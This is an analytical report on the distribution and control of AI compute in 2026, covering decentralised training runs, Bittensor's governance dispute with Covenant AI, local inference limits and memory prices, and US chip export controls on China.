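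The 2026 runs have not kept up with the 20-fold annual trend. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect had described 15 months earlier. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, the same rate as frontier models, though two runs are too few to establish a new trend. Pluralis-8B came later and was smaller than either. Staying on the trend would have required a decentralised run of about 10²⁵ operations by December 2026.

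Orion-100B has the most parameters of any internet-trained model, but its training used far less compute than Covenant-72B's. Macrocosmos split the model's 100 billion parameters across 48 Nvidia A100s in five American data centres and reached about 65 percent of the speed of machines in one place. It stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At the run's average speed, processing as many tokens as Covenant-72B would have taken almost four years. Macrocosmos chose all the machines itself but plans to admit outsiders later.

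| Run | Estimated compute | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---:|---:|
| Orion-100B (2026) | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6.0 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 |
| Marin 535B (2026, central, planned total) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 |

Outsiders can also get compute through donations. Marin, a public research project, began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for any one token, on hardware donated by the foundation of Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a plan to train the model on 18 trillion tokens and finish the main phase on 1 December. The run would take about five times the compute of Covenant-72B. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs, so many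 people can study the work, but one donor supplied the hardware.

A shortage of money and willing hardware owners now seems to limit decentralised training more than bandwidth does. Renting the chips that contributed to Covenant-72B for the whole run would have cost roughly $1.6 million, at $50 an hour for each participant. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If each of the 612 addresses that asked to join Pluralis-8B had brought one card of average speed, the pool would have matched the peak speed of only about 200 H100s. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

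Plenty of hardware could in principle join a decentralised run. Epoch AI points out that the largest data centre held less than 2 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, and some of the rest may sit idle for long periods. But hyperscalers own most of this hardware and can find other uses for spare chips. Epoch AI still expects decentralised runs to produce larger open-weight models some way behind the frontier, which matters for governments that plan to oversee training through large data centres.

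### The same methods in large companies

A company with several data centres can use these techniques to combine its own sites, an approach known as distributed training. It owns all the machines, so it doesn't need to check the work of strangers. It can also lay its own cables.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible network of 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The data centres would draw 10 gigawatts in total and could train a model with 100 times Grok 4's compute in about 100 days. They would exchange updates after every batch over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre at 6 million gigabits per second, 100 million times the speed of the home connection in the DeepSeek example. The fibre network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres,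 and using it would lengthen training by at most 5 percent.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get enough electricity, because these are simpler to run. But companies have already begun to train across sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

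DiLoCo lets companies train a model across distant data centres over much slower links than conventional synchronisation needs. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the conventional one. Models trained both ways scored almost the same on benchmarks, 64.1 percent against 64.4.

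Google's version also lets older and newer chips work on the same model, and it continues training when a whole group of chips fails. Douillard expects it to make unused compute useful wherever it is. Google owns the most AI chips, so it has more capacity to gain this way than any decentralised network.

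## Who controls Bittensor, a network that pays for AI work

Covenant AI recruited the machines for Covenant-72B through Bittensor, which pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. In April 2026 the company left Bittensor and accused one of the network's founders of controlling it. More than 100,000 wallets, the accounts that hold tokens, have taken part in the network, but changing its rules requires signatures from two of three keyholders.

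### How the network pays for work

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as generating text, storing files or training a model. A subnet's creator defines the task and how to judge it. Miners do the work, and validators score it. According to Lui and Sun's *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), the network gave 41 percent of each subnet's new tokens to miners, 41 percent to validators and their backers, and 18 percent to the subnet's owner. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, reports in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) that by March 2026 there were 128 subnets and the network was paying out about $1.2 million a day.

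A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, including delegated tokens. To stop a minority from inflating a favourite's score, the protocol sets a ceiling for each miner, the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support. If Sᵢ is validator i's share of the stake, Wᵢⱼ is its score for miner j and Cⱼ is the ceiling, the miner's total is

Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ)

and the miner receives Rⱼ/ΣR of the miners' reward.

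Suppose one validator has 60 percent of the stake and four others have 10 percent each. If the four give a miner 0.5 and the large one gives it 0.1, the ceiling is 0.1 and so is the miner's total, whereas a simple stake-weighted average would be 0.26. If the large validator gives 0.5 and the four give 0.1, the total is 0.34. The ceiling protects the network from a dishonest minority but not from a validator or coalition with most of the stake. Validators also earn less when their scores differ from the stake-weighted consensus, even if those scores are honest.

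### Stake before February 2025

Lui and Sun collected 6,664,830 daily records of stake and rewards from all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. The records cover 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake. The top 1 percent held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets could together form a majority.

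Rewards were less concentrated, with the top 1 percent receiving a median of about 24 percent. But validators' rewards closely followed their stake, with correlations of roughly 0.80 to 0.95 in most subnets. The correlation for miners was 0.50 to 0.80, which Lui and Sun take as evidence that economic power turns into earnings. For miners, however, higher earnings could be what leads to more stake, since a miner's own stake doesn't appear in the reward formula and Maymin notes that miners often stake the tokens they earn. Lui and Sun also found only a weak link between miners' rewards and their performance, but they measured performance by validators' approval, which is not an independent test of the work.

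In the same study, subnets with more wallets had a lower HHI of stake, with a correlation of −0.67, and older subnets were also less concentrated. Squaring the correlation suggests that the number of wallets accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in HHI between subnets. People who expect growth to disperse control can cite these findings, but they don't show that new wallets lowered concentration, since older subnets had more time both to attract wallets and to spread their tokens. The decline with age also levelled off after six months at an HHI of about 0.08, equivalent to twelve or thirteen equal holders.

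The percentage of wallets needed for a majority can also mislead by making a subnet seem easier to capture when the number of wallets that would have to collude hasn't changed. If ten wallets hold a majority of the stake in a subnet of 500, they make up 2 percent of its wallets. If 1,500 wallets with negligible stakes then join, the same ten make up 0.5 percent.

In Lui and Sun's daily, weekly and monthly snapshots, the median share of wallets needed for a majority stayed near 1 to 2 percent. Maymin reports that each subnet has at most 256 participants. If the same limit applied during the study, that share of a full subnet was about three to five wallets, and most of the 10,000 to 20,000 wallets counted in the largest subnets must have joined and left at different times.

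As with Ethereum validators, analysts must decide whether to group wallets by owner, because one person can own many. A large validator's wallet may also hold tokens that belong to thousands of delegators, so stake is a better guide to voting power than to ownership. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) shows how much such choices matter for two other networks' tokens, Chainlink and Uniswap. Balances were extremely unequal, with Gini coefficients of 0.990 and 0.998, but an HHI of the tokens' weekly movements was only about 400 on the 10,000-point scale. Grouping some of the addresses by owner raised the HHI to more than 650 for both tokens.

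Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile of wallets. In their tests, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20 percent. But a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting tokens among several wallets, unless the network could link those wallets to one owner.

Both authors work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and may benefit if Bittensor looks badly designed. But other researchers can check their calculations, because the records come from a data service that publishes the blockchain's history.

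### New tokens and new rules

The study's data stop on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards between subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided each subnet's share. Each subnet now has its own token, which people buy by putting TAO into a shared pool. The token's price is the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the number of subnet tokens there. At first, the subnets with the highest prices received the most new TAO. From November 2025, rewards depended on recent net purchases instead, and in July 2026 Bittensor went back to using prices (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*).

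This moved a decision from a committee to anyone willing to buy or sell, though people with more tokens still have more influence. A sale adds subnet tokens to the pool and removes TAO, while the product of the two amounts stays constant. Selling a tenth as many tokens as the pool holds therefore lowers the price by about 17 percent (1 − 1/1.1²). A large investor can cut a subnet's income by selling its tokens, without any special authority over the network.

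Maymin warns of a feedback loop in which subnets that attract money get more rewards and then attract more money. But between February 2025 and March 2026, the tokens of small subnets gained about one percentage point more per day than those of large ones, partly because a purchase of the same size raises the price more in a small pool.

The stake figures published since the change don't repeat Lui and Sun's measurement. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the root network, where validators receive a share of every subnet's rewards, held 5.4 million TAO, or 73 percent of all staked TAO. It doesn't list that stake by validator, but it promises to "break the monopolies on root" and says that stake tends to flow to validators that are already large.

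One of the large validators is Yuma, a subsidiary of the investment company Digital Currency Group. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* (2026) reported in September that Yuma had more than $200 million staked. That would be around 14 percent of all staked TAO, which was worth about $1.4 billion at the July price. The percentage is rough because the price may have changed by September and Yuma's total may include subnet tokens, but it suggests that one company holds a large share, though far from a majority.

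### Covenant AI's departure

The success of Covenant-72B helped TAO's price rise by 90 percent in March 2026, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet. On 9 April, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's main charge, that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still had effective control of the network even though he claimed he no longer ran it. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) describes Steeves's reply the next day.

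| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended rewards to Covenant AI's subnets | He has no power to do so | He sold subnet tokens, and sales reduce rewards |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability | He imposed a temporary restriction |
| He withdrew the subnets' infrastructure | He did not know what this meant | Nothing beyond the allegation |
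| He used large token sales as pressure | He sold less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams | He made the sales, but the motive is disputed |
| He controls the three keyholders | No answer in his reply | Three keyholders exist, but their independence is disputed |

The two accounts of the rewards are partly compatible. In April 2026 the protocol rewarded subnets for net purchases of their tokens, so Steeves's sales counted against Covenant AI just as anyone else's would. Steeves said that the three subnets were not running and that he had no more privilege than an ordinary holder. Dare's word "suspended" implies a direct order to stop the payments, but neither report offers evidence of one.

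On the day Covenant AI left, an anonymous website called Tao Papers published what it described as leaked documents and an analysis of the blockchain. The site claimed that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 had come from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two keyholders had signed within minutes. Unchained repeats the claim without confirming it. Blockchain records could show which keys signed and how quickly, but not whether the other signers had examined an upgrade beforehand or simply did as Steeves asked.

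### The three keys

Part of the argument can be settled from the official documentation, without relying on Dare or on leaked documents. A group called the Triumvirate can change any of the protocol's rules if two of its three members sign. The Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, appointed the members. In February 2026, two months before the dispute, Bittensor's developer documentation called this a "centralized model" and said it had helped the network get started.

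The foundation had already used its central position in an emergency. On 2 July 2024 a thief began draining users' wallets and eventually took about $8 million. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* reports that the foundation put the network's validators behind a firewall 35 minutes later, which halted all transactions. The halt probably saved users money, but it also showed that one organisation could stop the whole network.

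Even if Bittensor had ten times as many machines in a hundred countries, all of them would still work under whatever rules two keyholders had signed. The machines' owners have less power to resist than Bitcoin's users, who in 2017 blocked a change backed by miners with most of the network's computing power. According to Arbos's upgrade notes, the operators of Bittensor's nodes don't need to install new software to keep following the chain, so a signed upgrade takes effect without their agreement. The operators could still leave or organise a rival version of the network.

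Steeves denies that he can suspend rewards. Taken literally, his denial is about what he can do alone, but any two keyholders could change the reward rules together. The central question in Dare's complaint is whether Steeves can count on two signatures, and the public evidence is not enough to answer it.

### Changes since the dispute

Bittensor's own documentation, *Governance*, states in mid-2026 that the Triumvirate still makes privileged changes and that "there is no on-chain voting today." An earlier senate of large validators no longer exists. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026), an article from a blockchain services company, presents the network as already free of central control. It reports that Steeves became an ordinary participant in February 2026 and that the foundation abolished the post of chief executive. It also claims that decisions moved to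 votes on the blockchain, which conflicts with the documentation.

Subnet ownership has changed more. On the evening Covenant AI left, Steeves wrote that Bittensor would invent a form of ownership that depended on locking up tokens, and the network introduced it in July. Anyone can now challenge the owner of a subnet more than a year old by locking up its tokens. The challenger's claim, called conviction, grows with time. After t days it equals

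conviction = tokens locked × (1 − e^(−t/43))

at the rate in force in July. Since August a single challenger has needed conviction worth 18 percent of the eligible tokens, according to Bittensor's *Releases*. Someone who locks up 20 percent would reach that level after about 99 days. Tokens that the owner locks count in full immediately, which gives the owner an advantage.

The rule lets investors replace an owner who abandons a subnet, as some of them felt Covenant AI had done. But it did not limit the Triumvirate, which also had to switch the takeovers on, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Const is Steeves's online name.

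In October 2026 subnet owners gained the right to choose how to divide rewards, which had been fixed at 41 percent for miners, 41 percent for validators and 18 percent for owners. An owner may now take up to 33 percent, validators may receive at most 50 percent, and miners must receive at least 33 percent. The guaranteed share for miners, who supply the machines, has fallen by eight percentage points.

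Large validators don't always get their way either. TAO Daily's *A Lot Has Been Happening in Bittensor Lately, Let's Unpack Them* reports that in June 2026 Yuma asked the project to move more slowly on Root Reborn, a plan to change how validators handle their share of subnet rewards. Yuma had no formal vote on the plan. Steeves argued publicly for it, and it went live in July.

In May, Steeves proposed dissolving the foundation and starting votes on the blockchain that summer. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, describes the voting system as not yet deployed, and the project's list of releases showed no launch by 11 November. An earlier target was the end of 2026.

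Under the plan, only a selected group of up to 20 people could propose changes. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal within seven days. Up to 32 reviewers would then have between one and two days to stop it. Sixteen would be leading subnet owners, and sixteen would be the eligible validators with the most stake. A proposal would take effect unless a majority of reviewers voted against it, so not voting would have the same effect as approving. If all 32 were different people, cancelling a proposal would take 17 votes, so the subnet owners could not block one by themselves.

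This would give people outside the Triumvirate their first formal veto since the senate disappeared, but they still could not pass a change that the Triumvirate opposed. Half of the reviewers would get their seats because of the size of their stake, and the number of reviewers would not grow as more miners joined.

For now, the main check on the keyholders is that participants can leave. Covenant AI could continue its work elsewhere, and TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement that it was leaving. Holders lost about $500 million in market value, based on the token supply implied by BlockEden.xyz's figures that month. Such losses give keyholders who own TAO a strong reason not to drive out successful subnets.

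## Running open models on phones, laptops and private servers

Unlike Bittensor's miners, someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't depend on a network's keyholders. The developer can't withdraw the copy or suspend the user's account, and the user's questions stay on the machine. Better personal hardware therefore gives people a kind of control regardless of their share of the world's chips, though how useful that control is depends on how capable a model the machine can hold.

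### Why memory is the usual limit

A model the size of Covenant-72B uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 700-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations. Training Covenant-72B took nearly five billion times as many.

The best phone processors can perform more than 40 trillion operations per second, according to GSMA Intelligence's *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones*. In theory, that is enough to generate 2,500 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model, but the phone has to read every parameter from memory for each token. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 4 gigabytes. If the memory delivers 60 gigabytes per second, the phone can generate at most 15 tokens per second, and its processor spends most of the time waiting for data.

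Data centres reduce this waste by answering many users at once. They fetch each parameter once and apply it to all their users' requests, which a machine with a single user can't do.

The model also has to fit in memory. The space it needs, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits, and rounding them to 4 bits cuts the space to a quarter, usually with a small loss of quality.

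| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | A machine that can hold them |
|---|---:|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | A phone with 8 GB or more, or most new laptops |
| 35 billion | 17.5 GB | A gaming computer with one Nvidia RTX 5090 (32 GB) |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | A laptop or desktop with 64 GB |
| 1,000 billion | 500 GB | A server with eight Nvidia H100s (640 GB) |

The model also needs working memory to store data on every token it has processed. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, this data takes about a third of a megabyte per token, so a 100,000-token document would need 33 gigabytes, almost as much as the parameters.

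Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits per parameter, a machine reads about 11 gigabytes for each token but must hold all 118 gigabytes in memory. At around $30,000 per chip, the eight H100s in the table would cost about $240,000, which a hospital or an engineering firm might pay but few individuals could afford.

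### How far open models trail closed ones

Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months. Epoch AI measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and 7 points.

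The four-month lag may understate the gap. Since late 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so the 8-point gap equals about seven months of average progress. The two measures can differ because closed models improve in jumps. When a new one comes out, the gap in points widens at once, but the date when closed models first reached the open models' level stays the same.

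Other tests suggest that open models lag further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can train for public tests, so the private ones are probably a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work.

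Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that open models are catching up with closed ones faster. They measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. It took 8.5 months for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and 4.8 months for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. They describe the time as halving from one era to the next, but three eras are little evidence of a trend, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the start of the agent era. They also found that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but still preferred Fable for their own work.

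### Models that fit on one graphics card

Most people can't run the leading open models at home, so the gap between the best models and those that fit on consumer hardware matters more to them. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models often tune them for particular benchmarks.

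A 2026 model gives a similar result. In February, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters that fits on the same card at 4 bits. It scored 144.9 on the ECI, a level closed models had reached 10 or 11 months earlier, in March or April 2025. The best closed model in February 2026 scored almost 12 points higher. The comparison is rough because the score could be off by several points and rounding the parameters to 4 bits might lower it.

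The delay may be longer for demanding work. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicted that in about 18 months one RTX 5090 graphics card would match GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI*. If Osman is right, a single card will reach that level about 21 months after the closed models did. Osman promotes local AI, so the forecast is unlikely to be biased against it.

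Evidence on phones is more limited. According to Tunguz, a small Google model that runs on a phone matched GPT-4o, a leading model from 23 months earlier, on a test of short programming problems. That test has long been too easy for leading models.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Capable models can spread to home computers while the largest companies stay ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how, adapting an argument about training data from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). They write a model's performance p as

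p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance that a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect.

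Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Each dollar also buys 49 percent more compute annually, so the cost of reaching a given capability falls about ninefold a year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $112 million in a year and $12.5 million in two. Anyone with $12.5 million could then match today's leader, but would trail a company that still spent $1 billion, whose model would cost $80 billion to train today.

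This argument initially assumes that budgets stay constant. Pilz and colleagues then point out that the largest investors have raised theirs much faster than others, which widens their lead. They also describe cases where the lead matters less. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending brings little benefit and smaller developers can catch up. In securities trading or a lawsuit, by contrast, having even a slightly better model may bring most of the reward.

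The 2025 and 2026 figures support the access effect. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI in January 2026, slightly more than xAI's Grok 4 had scored in July 2025, with about one eighty-sixth of the training compute. Epoch AI labels the estimate of Grok 4's compute speculative, and xAI may have trained the model unusually inefficiently. GPT-5 scored 150 with perhaps 11 times Kimi's compute. Later developers can also copy the leaders' methods or train on their models' answers (distillation), so Kimi may have needed less compute partly because of other companies' earlier investment.

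The evidence also supports the performance effect, though less clearly. Closed models led when Epoch AI measured the gap in May 2026, and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress on advanced tests came from models that cost more to use. Kimi K3's result against Fable 5 is the main counterevidence.

Home users don't train these models, so they benefit from the access effect mainly when a developer publishes the parameters. A model that cost millions to train can be on thousands of private machines the day it is released, and users need only enough hardware to run it.

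### Running more copies and reasoning for longer

How much work people can get from the same model depends on their hardware. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. At 15 tokens per second, a phone would need 33 minutes to write 30,000 tokens, whereas a data centre could make several attempts at once and keep the best. The data centre's advantage has grown with the shift to reasoning. The best reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

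Pilz and colleagues expected large investors to keep an advantage in quantity even where models stop improving, because they can run more copies or faster ones. Fireworks, a cloud company that serves open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A home computer writing 50 tokens per second continuously would produce 4.3 million a day, so matching Fireworks would take about nine million such computers. That overstates the difference, since much of Fireworks' total is text that the models read, and they read faster than they write. Still, large numbers of people can use open models without owning the hardware that runs them.

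Long jobs are expensive to run even when the model is free. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A private owner can afford that occasionally, but not thousands of times a day.

Phones, laptops and other edge devices, which run software near their users, have a great deal of computing power in total. GSMA Intelligence counts about 5 billion smartphones. It credits Nvidia's H200 with 4,000 trillion operations per second. The H100 has the same peak speed, which on paper equals that of a hundred of the best phones combined. If every phone were as fast as the best ones, all 5 billion would equal 50 million H100s, two and a half times the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025.

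Most phones are much slower. They also have small batteries, overheat under sustained work and can't hold a large model. Deloitte puts 2025 sales of phones and computers with AI-accelerating chips in the hundreds of millions. As an illustration, if 500 million devices now reach 40 trillion operations per second each, together they amount to 5 million H100 equivalents, about what Google alone owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's AI chips excludes even gaming GPUs, so it doesn't show how much compute consumers have.

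### Who decides what people can run

The supply of open models depends on a few developers. Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 in 2023, but customers could use its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through Meta's service. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but not the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max or the newer Qwen 3.6 Plus. Licences can also limit what people do with published models, as Google's did for Gemma 3.

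A developer that stops publishing its models can't take back the copies people already have, but those copies quickly become outdated. At the recent pace, a model that matches the best closed one today would be 14 points behind in a year. Groups that pool consumer GPUs to train their own models are still far from replacing the large developers.

People who run a model locally don't need a cloud company to do it, but they still depend on chip companies. The RTX 5090 is an Nvidia product, and only a handful of firms design the main processors for phones and laptops. However, a chip company usually has little control over a chip once it has sold it.

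### Competition with data centres for memory

Data centres and personal devices compete for memory from the same three makers. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) explains that a silicon wafer used for data-centre memory is not available for phones or laptops. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from IDC's research, that AI orders and multi-year contracts now take up about half of the production capacity for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and NAND, which stores files.

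Memory prices rose by 50 percent in 2025, according to industry statistics cited by the German broadcaster DW, and then rose much faster. *AI keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch* (2026) reports that a shop manager in Hong Kong told AFP the price of 16 gigabytes had gone from between HK$300 and HK$400 to HK$1,500 since prices began rising in September 2025. In August 2026, IDC (2026) said DRAM and NAND costs had risen by more than 300 percent in a year. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, reports a smaller rise for one common chip, which had more than doubled in price in a year.

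None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, but the sales data suggest that it is large. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM makers' revenue rose by 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments grew by only about 4 percent, so revenue per unit rose about 4.5-fold. Some of that reflects a shift towards the expensive memory that AI chips use, so the price of the average consumer product probably rose by less. Any relief may be slow, since IDC expects the shortage to last until late 2028 (Hunt 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now*).

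At the Hong Kong shop's prices, the 500 gigabytes of memory needed for a trillion-parameter model would cost about $6,000, up from $1,200 to $1,600 before the shortage. Ordinary memory is also much slower than the memory on a data-centre chip. But smaller models have improved fast enough to more than offset the price rise for buyers whose tasks haven't changed. Qwen 3.5 Flash has less than a sixth of the parameters of Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba released seven months earlier, but scored within a point of it. The memory needed for a model at that level fell from 118 to 17.5 gigabytes, and its cost fell from roughly $280–380 before the shortage to $210.

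The shortage also affects how many people own a capable device. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports that IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14 percent in 2026 and another 12.6 percent in 2027, to 953 million, while the average price rises to $682. IDC also expects computer shipments to fall to 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005. HP said memory already makes up 35 percent of the cost of building a laptop, according to Tom's Guide's *'Largest drop ever'*.

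Cheap phones account for the whole decline in shipments. Shipments of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). The IDC figures imply that shipments of more expensive phones will rise slightly, from about 730 to 770 million, though some of these will be models that used to cost less than $200. Few of the cheap phones that will no longer be sold could have held an 8-billion-parameter model. More expensive devices may also become less useful for AI, because manufacturers can hold prices down by installing less memory, as heise's *High RAM prices* warned before the worst of the shortage.

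## American chip export controls and Chinese AI developers

Many of the strongest models that people can run on their own machines come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Leading Chinese developers rely heavily on American-designed chips, and since October 2022 the United States has limited how many they can get. So far the controls have held back these developers' hardware more than their models. Chinese companies own a small and falling share of the world's AI compute, but their best models trail the American leaders by only months.

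### Four years of controls

The first rules required licences to send China advanced chips or the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, tightened the rules for both in October 2023. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply the overseas sites of companies headquartered in China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment to the controls and extended American jurisdiction over goods made abroad, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

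Washington has also loosened its policy at times. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it four months later. In January 2026, officials began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A company may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a given chip as it ships to users in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The US government also takes a quarter of the sales, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

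### How American law reaches foreign factories

An advanced AI chip depends on a handful of firms for design software, printing machines, memory and packaging, so a government that can block any one of these steps can stop the chip from being made. The United States does this through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology. TSMC may therefore need American permission to make a chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer.

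Foundries must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show that it isn't. Without this rule, a Chinese company could design its own AI chip and have TSMC manufacture it. Since November 2026, foundries have had fewer ways to show this for designers in some countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

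The United States needs help from its allies to control exports of chipmaking equipment. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, notes that Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their own export rules and that the Dutch company ASML has restricted sales of its most advanced machines to China. The Dutch government therefore has considerable influence over whether the policy works.

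Controlling a sale also doesn't give a government control over how the buyer uses the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale and detect shipments through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

The same legal powers also apply to American developers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner, anywhere. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

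### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent access to chips they weren't allowed to import. For example, an operator in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's newest processors and rent them to a developer in Shenzhen over the internet. In August, The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reported that US officials were compiling a list of countries where this happened.

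The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated how much compute Chinese companies could access by any route, including smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports its figures. The table's middle row is the difference between the other two.

| Compute available to Chinese companies (H100e) | 2026 | 2027 forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
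| Rented from foreign data centres | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Other sources | 3.6 million | 6.0 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

Chinese companies are expected to have almost twice as much compute in 2027 as in 2026. Rented chips make up about a fifth of the 2026 total but more than two-fifths of the expected growth. Without any foreign rental, the companies would still have 30 percent more compute in 2027 than in 2026.

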